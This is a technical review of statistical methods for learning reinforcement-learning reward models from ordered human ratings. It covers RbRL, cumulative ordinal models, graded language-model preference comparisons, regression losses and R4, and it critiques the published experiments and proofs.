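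Q(0) = 1 / (1 + 2e^(−k(1 − R)))

ERL-VLM's formula has no k, which amounts to k = 1. The worst clip in the batch then has a 58% chance of "bad" and the best only 33%, although all received the same label. The reward model can lower the loss only by moving the other clips closer to the worst one. In ERL-VLM's drawer-opening tests, a reward model trained in the ordinary way predicted the dominant class almost regardless of what the robot did.

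ERL-VLM uses two remedies for class imbalance: it includes clips from every class in each batch (stratified sampling), and it gives labels from rare classes more weight in the loss. Stratified sampling changes the class counts but does not bias the boundaries. In a correctly ordered batch, for example, the boundary between bad and neutral still falls between the best bad clip and the worst neutral one. The remedies clearly helped on two of three simulated manipulation tasks, opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole, but each result comes from only three runs.

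Giving rare labels more weight also amplifies their errors, a problem that does not appear in the drawer task. In the earlier example with 10% random answers, about 32 of the 78 "good" labels are wrong, compared with only a few of the 753 "bad" ones, so the extra weight goes to the least reliable labels.

Kharyal and colleagues addressed the imbalance by changing the classes. For the first 40 labels on a walking task, their simulated rater split returns below 100 into eight classes to distinguish between poor attempts. It later merged these classes into three. This suits their ranking loss, which has no boundaries. In RbRL, a merge would change the class counts and therefore the boundaries applied to every clip already rated.

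### Does k = 1 work best?

Rose and colleagues, who give the only systematic advice on k, recommend keeping it near 1. They base this on the experiments described earlier, in which k = 1 beat four other values in four of the six combinations of robot and number of classes. Each robot learned from 1,000 or 2,000 simulated labels.

The averages don't support a much stronger conclusion. On the walker with six classes, k = 1 scored 931 and the other four values scored between 912 and 916, a difference of about 2%. The study's tables give widely different returns for this setting, so a lead of 15 points is weak evidence that k = 1 is better.

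On the four-legged robot with six classes, the averages range from 228 to 478 depending on k, but this difference may be noise. The higher average has a standard error of 138, and the lower one is reported as 228.37 ± 228.37. A standard error exactly equal to the average would require every run but one to score zero, so this is more likely a copying mistake. If both errors are correct, the gap of 250 is smaller than its standard error of about 266. Rose and colleagues do not state how many runs each average includes.

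Counting wins gives slightly stronger, but still weak, evidence for k = 1. If k had no effect, one of the five values would still win at least four of the six combinations about 8% of the time.

Other choices in the set-up affect the results much more. In a separate study with six classes, the same group got 798 from ordinary RbRL on the walker and 200 on the four-legged robot. Kharyal and colleagues got 77 on the walker with their own version of the set-up, which trained for a quarter as long. Anyone who sees an improvement after changing k from 10 to 1 would need quite a few runs to be sure that k caused it.

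The simulated raters never made mistakes, so the experiments also could not show how k should change with noise. The best value for real people could be lower, because a low k limits the effect of a wrong label, or higher, because real labels make it more important to separate a clear "bad" from a borderline one. RbRL seems sensitive to errors. When Kharyal and colleagues moved 10% of simulated labels up or down by one class on a pole-balancing task, RbRL failed to learn the task.

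k = 1 is a reasonable first setting for training an agent, and ERL-VLM's results suggest that it can also work with imperfect labels. It is not an estimate of how noisy human ratings are. Rose and colleagues did not test values of k above 10, although White and colleagues illustrate the formula with k = 30.

Two smaller tests from the same study are relevant to fitting. The first compared rating standards on the cheetah, with five runs per setting. Count matching should at least partly absorb a change in standards. If the rater of the ten clips becomes stricter and calls six bad, three neutral and one good, the boundaries move up to 0.475 and 0.95, and every clip stays in the band that matches its label. But the widths of the bands change, which also changes the sharpness of the curves. This may be why the midpoint formula, which gives no bonus to wide classes, was more stable. The second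 tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. This test had only three runs, too few to settle whether dropout helps.

### Using the labels to steer the policy

In the loop above, a label affects the agent only through the reward model. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also uses the rated clips to push the policy away from behaviour that the rater disliked.

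Their method stores the clips of each class separately and fits a multivariate normal distribution to the states and actions in each store, and another to the agent's current behaviour. It then calculates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between each class below the top one and the current policy. The policy's objective includes these divergences alongside the learned reward, with a weight of 1.0 for the lowest class, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06. For the walking robot, bad clips would repel the policy twice as strongly as neutral ones, and good clips would not repel it. The added terms don't need boundaries, normalisation or k.

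The printed formulas do not quite match this description. The update subtracts the divergences and then performs gradient ascent, which under the usual definition of KL divergence would draw the policy towards the disliked clips. But the printed definition also reverses the sign of the term that compares averages. As printed, the formulas would therefore push the policy's average behaviour away from the disliked clips while making its spread more like theirs. Readers who want to reproduce the method would have to check the code.

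Wu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RbRL on six simulated tasks, with three to six classes and ten runs per setting. Their method had the higher average in 22 of 24 settings. The most striking gain, 226% on the four-legged robot with five classes, is doubtful because the result (742.05 ± 50.99) exactly matches one for the walker with four classes. Only three of the other 23 differences are more than twice their combined standard error, but 21 favour the new method, which would be surprising if it made no difference.

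Both cases in which the method did worse used three classes, one on the four-legged robot and the other on a task of spinning an object with a finger. Wu and colleagues suggest that with so few classes the low-rated clips form a broad, mixed group, so pushing the policy away from all of them gives it little direction. They did not test other weights and call the choice of weights an open question. The method also lets a mistaken label affect the policy in a second way. If the rater hits the wrong key and calls a good stride bad, the error distorts the reward model and also adds that stride to the behaviour the policy is trained to avoid.

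## The cumulative model with learned boundaries

Statisticians usually model ordered classes by assuming that the rater forms an impression of the clip, equal to its return plus a random error, and reports the class in which that impression falls. A clip with a return of 0.5 may seem like a 0.42 to her on one viewing and a 0.71 on the next. If her boundaries are at 1/3 and 2/3, she says "neutral" the first time and "good" the second.

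### From impression to class

Let s be the scale of the error, and let F(x) be the chance that the error, divided by s, is below x. The rater picks class i or a lower one when her impression is below B_(i+1), so

P(class i or lower) = F((B_(i+1) − R) / s)

This running total gives the cumulative model its name. The probability of class i alone is the difference between two totals:

Q(i) = F((B_(i+1) − R) / s) − F((B_i − R) / s)

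The outer boundaries, B_0 and B_n, are now minus and plus infinity, because an impression can fall outside the range of the true returns.

The ordered logit model uses the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For the clip at R = 0.5 with s = 0.1, the two boundaries are 1.67 error units below and above the return. F(−1.67) is 0.16 and F(1.67) is 0.84, so the probabilities of bad, neutral and good are 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16.

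The ordered probit model uses the normal distribution instead. In *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, Jackman writes it as a weighted sum of known variables plus a normal error with standard deviation 1, and thresholds divide this sum into classes. If the error has standard deviation 0.17, the clip's probabilities are 0.16, 0.67 and 0.16, almost the same as before.

The two versions differ more in the tails. If someone labels the worst clip "good", the logit model gives that label a probability of about 0.0013, which adds 6.7 to the loss. The probit model gives it 0.00004, which adds 10. The logit loss grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the boundary and the probit loss with its square, so extreme labeling mistakes affect the fit less under the logit model.

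Peter McCullagh called the ordered logit the proportional odds model in a 1980 paper. When R rises, the odds that the rater chooses a class above a boundary grow by the same factor at every boundary. If s is 0.1 and R rises by 0.1, that factor is 2.72. For example, as R goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the odds of "neutral or good" against "bad" rise from 5.3 to 14.4, and the odds of "good" against the rest rise from 0.19 to 0.51.

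Older applications usually model the quantity behind the labels as a weighted sum of a few measured variables. In *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) replaced the sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and kept a generalised probit for the labels. The function can then be nonlinear, and each item gets a range of plausible values instead of a single one. The calculation has no exact solution with class labels, so they derived two approximations and used them to learn the model's settings from the data. A neural reward model is similarly flexible but produces only one value per clip, so RbRL needs an ensemble to estimate where the model is uncertain.

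### The curves next to the softmax curves

The ordered logit and the softmax rating model are the same for two classes when k = 1/s, and differ slightly for three equal classes. The table uses s = 0.1 for the cumulative model and k = 13.1 for the softmax model, values chosen so that the models agree on a clip in the centre of the neutral band.

| R | cumulative: bad | neutral | good | softmax: bad | neutral | good |
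|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.966 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| 1/6 | 0.841 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.809 | 0.188 | 0.002 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.034 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.026 |
| 1/2 | 0.159 | 0.682 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.682 | 0.159 |

The largest gap in the table is less than 0.04. Telling 0.84 from 0.81 with any confidence would take more than 500 ratings of clips at that one return. Agresti (1999) similarly wrote that cumulative models and softmax-type models usually fit well in similar situations and lead to similar conclusions. When both fit, he suggested choosing by interpretation, with the softmax type for questions about particular classes and the cumulative type for questions about an underlying continuous quantity. A return is such a quantity, which is an argument for the cumulative model here.

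White and colleagues' claim that a class is most probable at its midpoint holds for every inner class of the cumulative model if the error is symmetric and single-peaked. As R rises, some impressions enter the neutral band from below and others leave it at the top. The probability of "neutral" peaks where these two effects balance, which is halfway between the boundaries. The peak stays there at any noise level. The widths of the other classes don't move it either, because the only boundaries that affect Q(i) are the class's own two. The end classes still peak at the ends of the range, as in the softmax model.

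The boundaries also have slightly different meanings in the two models. At B_1, the cumulative model gives "bad" a probability of exactly one half, with the other half shared among the higher classes, while the softmax model makes "bad" and "neutral" equally likely. In the table's example, "bad" and "neutral" become equally likely under the cumulative model at a slightly higher value, R = 0.341.

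Narrow classes behave differently in the two models. In RbRL, any class with nonzero width is the most likely one somewhere. In the ordered logit with three classes, the middle class is never the most likely one if it is narrower than about 1.39s, because the error moves most impressions outside it. At exactly that width, the three probabilities at the centre of the class are one third each. With more classes, the limit depends on the widths of the other classes. A class of zero width has zero probability everywhere in the ordered logit, while RbRL can still give an unused class a probability of one third. If the rater has not yet called anything "good", fitting the ordered logit moves the top boundary upwards until that class adds nothing to the loss.

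Merging classes is also easier in the cumulative model. If a researcher combines "bad" and "neutral" into "not good", their probabilities are added and the boundary between them disappears, while the other boundary and the noise stay the same. In a softmax model, the probabilities after merging do not generally fit the softmax formula for two classes.

A label moves the return by a simple rule in the ordered logit:

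d log Q(c) / dR = (P(lower class) − P(higher class)) / s

where "lower" and "higher" are relative to the class c that the rater chose. If she calls the clip at 0.5 good, the chance of a lower class was 0.84, so the push is 8.4. The matching softmax model gives 8.7. For a mistaken "good" on the worst clip, the pushes are 10 and 17. No label can push harder than 1/s in the ordered logit, which limits the force of each mistake, though the limit is high when s is small.

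The model's main restriction is that it assumes the error has the same scale everywhere, but raters may be surer about falls than about fine differences between good gaits. For cases where the model fits poorly, Agresti lists remedies such as an asymmetric error curve, extra terms in the predictor, and parameters that let the error's spread vary.

### What the labels cannot fix

Adding 3 to every return and every boundary changes no probability, because the formula contains only differences. Doubling the returns, the boundaries and s together also changes nothing. For example, a clip at 0.5 with boundaries 1/3 and 2/3 and s = 0.1 has the same label probabilities as a clip at 0 with boundaries −1.67 and 1.67 and s = 1. Labels can therefore show how far a clip is from a boundary in units of the rater's error, but they cannot determine the origin or unit of the returns.

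Setting s to 1 and one boundary to 0 removes the ambiguity by fixing the unit and the origin. The spread of the learned returns then reflects how noisy the rater is. Returns spread widely if the rater is consistent and cluster within a unit or two of the boundaries if the rater is erratic.

The fit has a finite best scale only if the labels contain some contradiction. Suppose the reward model already puts every clip in the band that matches its label. With s = 1 and boundaries at ±1.67, a clip labeled neutral with a return of 0 has a 68% chance of receiving that label. Doubling all returns and boundaries raises this to 93%, and doubling them again raises it to 99.7%. Every other label also becomes more probable, so the fit keeps improving as the scale grows.

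A theorem in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where some solution puts every training example on the correct side of every boundary. Multiplying that solution's rewards and boundaries by any number above 1 strictly lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows. If an example is on the wrong side of a boundary, its loss grows in proportion to the multiplier, so contradictory labels would normally limit the scale. But a large neural network can often memorise its training labels, including the mistakes, so noisy ratings don't guarantee a finite scale.

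Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

λ (B_1² + … + B_(n−1)²)

The formula uses this report's notation for ratings, but Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to comparisons. The penalty discourages large boundaries. For ratings, it would also fix the origin, because the sum of squares is smallest when the boundaries are centred on zero.

The penalty applies only to the boundaries, so it does not ensure a finite best solution, although Afsharrad and colleagues say it does. No boundary lies above the top class, so a sufficiently flexible reward model can keep raising the returns of the best clips, lowering the loss a little each time. An additional penalty on the returns would fix this.

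In practice, the rewards leveled off. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a language-model reward function with the penalty weight λ set to 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the penalty, the boundaries grew throughout training, the outer ones fastest. With λ = 1, the boundaries settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they jumped between stable phases, and the researchers excluded model versions saved during the jumps because their rewards were less reliable. In a wider search, λ values between 0.1 and 5 worked best.

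RbRL avoids the problem because normalisation removes both the shift and the stretch, and the chosen k fixes the noise level, but the labels cannot correct a wrong k. The cumulative model can learn the noise level from contradictory labels. When the network fits every label, though, λ largely determines the scale, so the noise level again depends partly on a hand-picked value.

### Two ways to fit the boundaries

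Gradient descent can adjust the boundaries together with the reward model, provided the boundaries stay in order. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the first boundary directly and obtain each later one by adding the exponential of a free parameter to the previous one. An exponential is always positive, so the boundaries cannot cross.

The most direct loss is the same cross-entropy as in RbRL, with a different formula for Q. The alternative is the all-threshold loss, which treats a label as the answers to several yes-or-no questions. A label of "neutral" means that the clip is above the first boundary and below the second. The loss is the sum of the negative logs of the logistic probabilities of the correct answers. For the neutral clip at 0.5, each correct answer has a probability of 0.84, so the loss is 0.35, compared with 0.38 for the cross-entropy.

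The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for each boundary a mistake crosses, and mistakes further from the truth cross more boundaries. For a "good" label on the worst clip, the penalty is 3.4 at the first boundary and 6.7 at the second, or 10 in total, while the likelihood loss is 6.7. The all-threshold loss does not correspond to a probability model over classes. At R = 0.5, converting its three possible losses to probabilities gives 0.13, 0.71 and 0.13, which add up to 0.975 instead of 1.

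The all-threshold loss is, however, closely related to RbRL's count-matching rule. Setting the derivative for each boundary to zero shows that, without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the expected number of clips above that boundary equals the number the rater put there. RbRL matches these counts with a hard cut instead of on average.

Learned boundaries are therefore not much more robust to lopsided errors than RbRL's. In the earlier ten-clip example, with returns held fixed and s = 0.1, the correct labels put the all-threshold boundary between neutral and good at 0.77, close to RbRL's 0.75. If the rater mislabels the clips with returns 0.30 and 0.35 as good, the all-threshold boundary drops to 0.49 and RbRL's drops to 0.475.

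The models respond differently to rating errors that leave the counts unchanged. If the rater calls the worst clip good and the best one bad, RbRL's boundaries and k stay the same, but a cumulative model with a free scale can fit the swap by estimating more noise, which brings all the returns closer together in error units.

### Graded comparisons of language-model answers

Afsharrad and colleagues developed their method for comparisons. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a tie in the middle. The cumulative model can be used for these comparisons if the difference between the two answers' rewards replaces the return. Six boundaries then divide the possible differences into seven bands, and the band around zero is a tie.

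Comparisons have a natural zero point, because two answers of equal quality differ by zero. Swapping the answers should turn "slightly better" into "slightly worse", so the boundaries below zero should mirror those above it, which leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. A rating of a single clip involves no second item to swap, so this symmetry cannot reduce the number of boundaries to learn.

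Earlier researchers chose the corresponding numbers by hand. Llama 2's developers required reward gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, from the strongest preference to the weakest. Others multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, or treated each grade as a fixed probability that the first answer is better.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give that last idea a clearer basis in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer this answer, and then training the reward model to predict 0.75. The method needs no boundaries, but the labels must match the true share of people on average. If 80% of people prefer an answer and the only grades are worse, equal and better (0, 0.5 and 1), annotators could meet this condition by saying "equal" 40% of the time and "better" 60%, which averages 0.8. The cumulative model does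 not require this, because it learns what annotators mean by "slightly" from how they use it.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. Among six methods, the symmetric likelihood version had the best average in seven of the 12 combinations, the all-threshold loss in one, and the version with six free boundaries in none. The results favour the symmetric version but don't show the consistent advantage claimed in the paper. The experiments also used a single random seed.

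An indexing error may have worsened the all-threshold loss's results. As printed, its rule puts a "slightly better" pair in the band that the likelihood formula uses for ties, so a tie and a slight preference have the same loss, and every stronger preference is one band too low. If the code contains the same rule, the comparison between the two losses is unfair.

The free scale also complicates one of the paper's results. On pairs that the models ranked wrongly, the average gap in reward was 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for the symmetric version, which Afsharrad and colleagues interpret as much milder errors. But the penalty on the boundaries keeps the symmetric version's rewards small. Dividing the Bradley-Terry model's rewards by eight would shrink its errors about as much without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's gap by its typical gap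 on correctly ranked pairs.

### Can the boundaries wait until afterwards?

A simpler approach is to train a reward model in the usual way and add the boundaries later. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained three reward models with the older methods, froze them, and fitted six boundaries to their reward differences with the likelihood loss. A fourth model learned its boundaries and rewards together. The researchers then compared each model's predicted level with the human label.

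| Method | Mean error, training set (8,677 pairs) | Mean error, test set (448 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, boundaries later | 1.32 | 2.67 |
| Required gaps, boundaries later | 0.99 | 2.18 |
| Fixed probabilities, boundaries later | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Boundaries learned jointly | 0.44 | 1.06 |

Joint fitting missed by about one level on average, and the best alternative missed by 1.73 levels. With 448 pairs, each average probably has a sampling error of 0.1 or less, so the choice of test items does not explain the gap. Chance differences between training runs might explain some of it, because every model used the same single seed.

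The procedure also puts later fitting at a disadvantage because it lets the boundaries move but keeps the scale fixed. The frozen models had learned rewards under other losses, so their reward differences could easily be several times too large or too small for an error of scale 1. When the differences are too large, each confident mistake produces a large loss and can shift a boundary towards it. Dividing all the differences by one extra parameter would have solved this.

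The second disadvantage is that the researchers fitted the boundaries on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. A model separates pairs it has memorised more cleanly than new ones, so boundaries that suit the training set may be wrong for the test set. The usual precaution is to fit them on pairs kept out of training. The large gaps between the two columns for the first two methods are consistent with this problem. The experiment supports joint fitting over this form of later fitting, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain over a better method of later fitting.

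Afsharrad and colleagues treat predicting the level whose band contains the reward difference as equivalent to predicting the most probable level. The two predictions can differ when a band is narrow. If the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a reward difference of 1 lies in the "slightly better" band. But that level has a probability of 0.24, while the next level up has a probability of 0.26.

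### Probabilities straight from a language model

A large language model can also give class probabilities without boundaries or an error curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model that reads an answer and assigns probabilities to quality levels from 1 to 9. It takes the language model's probabilities for the digits "1" to "9" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. The distribution can have any shape, including two peaks for an answer that people disagree about.

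The training data are ordinary pairwise preferences. The model treats the two answers' levels as independent draws, and training raises the chance that the preferred answer gets the higher one. With three levels, suppose the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the other has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred answer scores higher with probability

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63

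The other answer scores higher with probability 0.11, and the two tie with probability 0.26. Ties count against the model, so training also pushes the two distributions apart.

The scale is again not fixed, because this objective depends only on the order of the levels. Moving probability to higher levels for the preferred answer never makes the objective worse. The levels stop at 9, so the scale cannot grow without limit, but the probability can concentrate at the two ends. Preferences alone do not determine what a 7 means, so any meaning it has comes from how the language model already used numbers.

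To give the levels an absolute meaning, the researchers add the labels bad, normal and good, and assign them levels 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. These bands serve as class boundaries, but the researchers set them by hand. In the first version of the method, the objective includes only combinations of levels inside the labelled bands. For a good answer paired with a bad one, the objective is the first answer's probability of "good" times the second's probability of "bad". The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of two ordinary cross-entropy losses, which is what a rating model would use for two separate ratings.

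In this version, the loss is the same whether a good answer is rated 7 or 9. The final version, called Region Flooding Tuning, extends the permitted combinations of ratings into a triangle, so that moving the two answers' ratings further apart still lowers the loss. Removing the extension lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on a benchmark of answers whose correctness can be checked.

The researchers trained versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 preference pairs. Replacing their objective with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Adding the quality labels changed the average over four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, so the labels had little effect on ranking in general. The researchers attribute this to noise in the labels, most of which came from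 an AI model with simple manual corrections. On a role-play task with more careful labels, the gain was 1.1 points, or 2.1 when training also included general preference pairs without quality labels.

The labels had a clearer effect on the levels themselves. Experts picked 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. Without quality labels in training, the 32-billion-parameter model generally scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Training with the labels moved the good answers' scores towards 7–9 and the bad answers' scores towards 1–3. The average gap between the model's confidence in a quality band and how often it was right fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

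Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the method averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities. Using the most probable level instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because many answers then received the same reward. The average treats the step from level 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, although the preference objective would be the same if the levels were assigned any other increasing set of numbers.

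## Treating ratings as numbers or ranks

A model that averages rating levels into a single reward is already treating ratings as numbers. Regression does so from the start. It gives each class a number, usually its index c, and trains the reward model to bring the clip's return close to that number. The loss for one clip is

(G − c)²

where c is 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. Regression needs no boundaries, no k and no normalisation, and it fixes the origin and unit of the return. A clip that always gets "neutral" should have a return of 1.

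Regression assumes equal steps between classes, so moving from bad to neutral counts as much as moving from neutral to good. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that labels of this kind carry only an order, so the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would serve as well as 1 to 5. The choice of numbers matters when a rater is inconsistent, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average label. For example, if a rater always calls clip A neutral, and calls clip B bad half the time and good the other half, then scoring bad, neutral and good as 0, 1 and 2 gives both clips an average of 1. With 0, 1 and 3, clip B scores higher, at 1.5 to 1, and with 0, 2 and 3, clip A scores higher, at 2 to 1.5.

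Researchers often treat ratings as numbers. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and counted 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance on ordered ratings, compared with ten uses of the cumulative model.

Regression on ratings distorts the reward even when the classes are equally spaced. If the rater follows the ordered logit of the previous section, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3 and s = 0.1, her average rating is 0.04 at R = 0, 0.17 at 1/6, 0.53 at 1/3 and 1 at 1/2. Raising R by 1/6 therefore adds 0.13 to the average near the bottom of the range and 0.47 near the middle. The average also rises slowly near the top, so a regression reward gives the agent little for improving a gait that is already good.

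### Mixing regression with classification

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) keep RbRL's cross-entropy loss and add a regression loss. They argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, treating a rating of 3 as no closer to 4 than to 1. That is true of an ordinary classifier but not of RbRL, which computes every class score from one return. With three equal classes and k = 30, rating the worst clip "neutral" adds 6.7 to the loss, and rating it "good" adds 20.

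For the regression part, they convert the class c of a clip with T steps into the target

log(1 + αTc)

with α = 0.5. The logarithm compresses high ratings, which they expect to make training more stable when most early labels are low. For a clip of 50 steps, the targets for bad, neutral and good are 0, 3.26 and 3.93. The step from bad to neutral is therefore almost five times as large as the step from neutral to good. This ratio comes from the clip length and a hand-picked α, and the ratings have no influence on it.

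The regression loss, L_reg, is the squared gap between the target and the clip's return before normalisation. The full loss combines it with the cross-entropy, L_CE:

L = L_CE / (2λ_c²) + log λ_c + L_reg / (2λ_r²) + log λ_r

Gradient descent adjusts λ_c and λ_r along with the reward model. A small λ gives its term a large weight, and the logarithms keep the λs from growing so large that both terms vanish. Wu and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's confidence in classification and in regression.

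The formula supports a simpler reading. For a given reward model, L is lowest when λ_c² = L_CE and λ_r² = L_reg. Substituting these values gives

L = 1 + ½ log(L_CE × L_reg)

With the best weights, training therefore minimises the product of the two losses. Halving either loss lowers L by 0.35, however large that loss is. The smaller loss gets the larger weight, whether or not it describes the rater better. If the reward model can match every target exactly, which is possible when the labels contain no errors, L_reg approaches zero and L falls without limit.

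Wu and colleagues derive the classification weight from a softmax with a learned scale. An exact version would divide every class score by that scale, which would amount to learning k from the labels. Their formula instead multiplies the computed cross-entropy by the weight, so k stays at 30.

They tested the method on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs, using two to six rating classes. In each setting they gave the reward model 2,000 simulated ratings from early in training, trained the agent for 4 million steps and repeated this ten times. They report that the combined loss consistently beat RbRL. It also beat nearly every reduced version, though equal weights or regression alone did slightly better in a few cases on the pole-balancing and walking tasks.

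They add that, with a suitable number of classes, the method beat an agent trained on the true reward in every task. But picking the best of five class counts after seeing the results gives the method five chances to the other agent's one. The simulated raters also made no mistakes, so the experiments don't show whether regression helps when people rate inconsistently.

### R4: learning from the order

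If the size of the steps is unknown, one option is to use only the order of the classes. Kharyal and colleagues do this in R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. Its loss takes four steps to compute:

1. Draw one clip at random from each class.
2. Compute each clip's return under the reward model.
3. Rank the returns from 0 (lowest) to n−1 (highest).
4. Average the squared gaps between each clip's rank and its class.

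Since each class from 0 to n−1 appears exactly once in a draw, the loss is zero when the returns put the clips in the right order. In the paper's worked example, three clips have classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. This swaps the neutral and bad clips, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. In the experiments, each update averages the loss over 64 such draws.

Ordinary ranks don't work with gradient descent, because they stay constant as the returns change and then jump when two clips swap ranks. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) developed the soft ranks that R4 uses. For three clips, the six possible rankings are the corners of a hexagon. The method divides the returns by a smoothing strength ε and finds the point of the hexagon nearest to the result. Well-separated returns give a corner, which is an ordinary ranking, while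 close returns give a point between corners.

Suppose ε = 1, as in R4's main experiments, and the bad, neutral and good clips have returns of 1.4, 1.0 and 4. The bad clip is wrongly above the neutral one, but only by 0.4, so their soft ranks are 0.7 and 0.3. The loss is 0.33, and a gradient step lowers the bad clip's return and raises the neutral clip's.

If the returns are 3, 1 and 6, the mistake is larger, but the gradient is zero. Once every gap between returns is at least ε, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks and small changes in the returns no longer affect them, so the loss stays at 2/3. The paper's own example has the same problem, because its soft ranks are whole numbers.

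In practice, such large mistakes may be rare. A new network usually produces small rewards, Kharyal and colleagues penalise large ones, and other draws keep changing the same network. On a pendulum task, 83% of runs with ε between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy. Still, a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of clips from different classes would also use only the order, and its gradient is strongest for large mistakes. Another option is a smoother ranker, and *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) offers one that is differentiable everywhere. It runs more slowly, but that would hardly matter when each draw contains only a few clips.

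There is some evidence from another field that ranking the predictions first works better than plain regression on rank numbers. Blondel and colleagues trained linear models to predict complete rankings, with and without the soft-ranking step. With the step, results improved on 15 of 21 datasets, changed little on four and got worse on two.

### The theorem

R4's main theorem assumes that the rater sorts clips by their true return without error, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the ranker gives exact ranks. Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises R4's loss if and only if it is valid, meaning that it gives every clip a higher return than all clips from lower classes.

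If a reward function is valid, the ranks in every draw match the classes, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero, the ranks match the classes in every possible draw, so the reward function is valid.

A second theorem allows each soft rank to be off by almost 0.45 with three classes and almost 0.37 with six. The limit ensures that even the smallest ordering mistake, a swap of two neighbouring clips, adds more to the loss than the ranker's own errors do. No continuous ranker can stay within this limit for every set of returns. As two returns approach each other, their soft ranks converge while their true ranks stay one apart, so at least one soft rank must be off by about 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover valid reward functions with near-ties, unless their rewards are multiplied by a number large enough to widen the gaps.

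Other losses have the same guarantee, because any loss that is zero exactly when the order is right has the same solutions. The cumulative model comes close, since scaling up any valid reward function and its boundaries brings its loss towards zero.

### Does RbRL exclude the true reward?

Kharyal and colleagues also claim that the true reward does not generally minimise RbRL's loss. Their proof assumes that this loss is lowest when every clip's return is at the midpoint or a boundary of its class. They then consider a true reward that puts every clip's return slightly above the midpoint, which would not minimise the loss under that assumption.

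The premise is wrong in general, as the gradient of the softmax model showed, but the conclusion is right for error-free labels. With a fixed k, a reward model that puts all the bad clips together at the bottom of the range has a lower loss than the true reward, which gives them distinct values. RbRL's formula gives mistakes a nonzero probability at any finite k, so it does not fit a rater who never makes any.

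The claim fails if raters draw their labels from the probabilities in the formula. Suppose a clip has true class probabilities p(0), …, p(n−1). Its expected cross-entropy is

−p(0) log Q(0) − … − p(n−1) log Q(n−1)

*On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) explains that this sum is smallest when Q equals p, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that no other probabilities do as well. When k and the boundaries are correct, the true reward produces these probabilities, so it is a minimiser.

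For example, suppose there are three equal classes, k = 30, and a clip has a true return of 0.6, above the neutral midpoint. The rater calls it neutral 79% of the time, good 21% and bad 0.4%. The expected loss is 0.54 if the predicted return equals the true return, 0.77 if it is at the midpoint and 0.72 if it is at the boundary at 2/3. The occasional "good" labels keep the predicted return above the midpoint.

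In practice, RbRL is still not guaranteed to find the true reward, because its noise parameter k is set by hand and its boundaries depend on label counts. Suppose the rater's true k is 10 but the model uses 30. With the boundaries fixed, a clip with a true return of 0.83 fits best at about 0.72, because the model accounts for her inconsistent labels by placing the clip closer to the boundary. The valid criticism of RbRL is that its noise setting can be wrong, with error-free labels as an extreme case.

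### R4 with noisy labels

Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy labels separately. Let μ be the average rating that a clip would receive. The expected squared gap between its rank and its label is

(rank − μ)² + variance of the label

The variance doesn't depend on the reward model, so the loss is lowest when the rank equals μ. The R4 paper concludes that R4 recovers the right order even if many labels are wrong, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. For example, if a rater scores clips 0, 1 or 2 and answers at random 10% of the time, bad, neutral and good clips average 0.1, 1 and 1.9, which is still the right order.

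Averaging noisy ratings requires assigning numbers to the classes, which reintroduces the assumption of equal steps between them. Clip A, always rated "neutral", and clip B, rated "bad" and "good" equally often, have the same average rating μ only because the classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2.

The analysis also leaves out R4's sampling by class, as Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge. R4 draws every class equally often, so labels from a rare class get extra weight, and if a class has only one clip, that clip appears in every draw.

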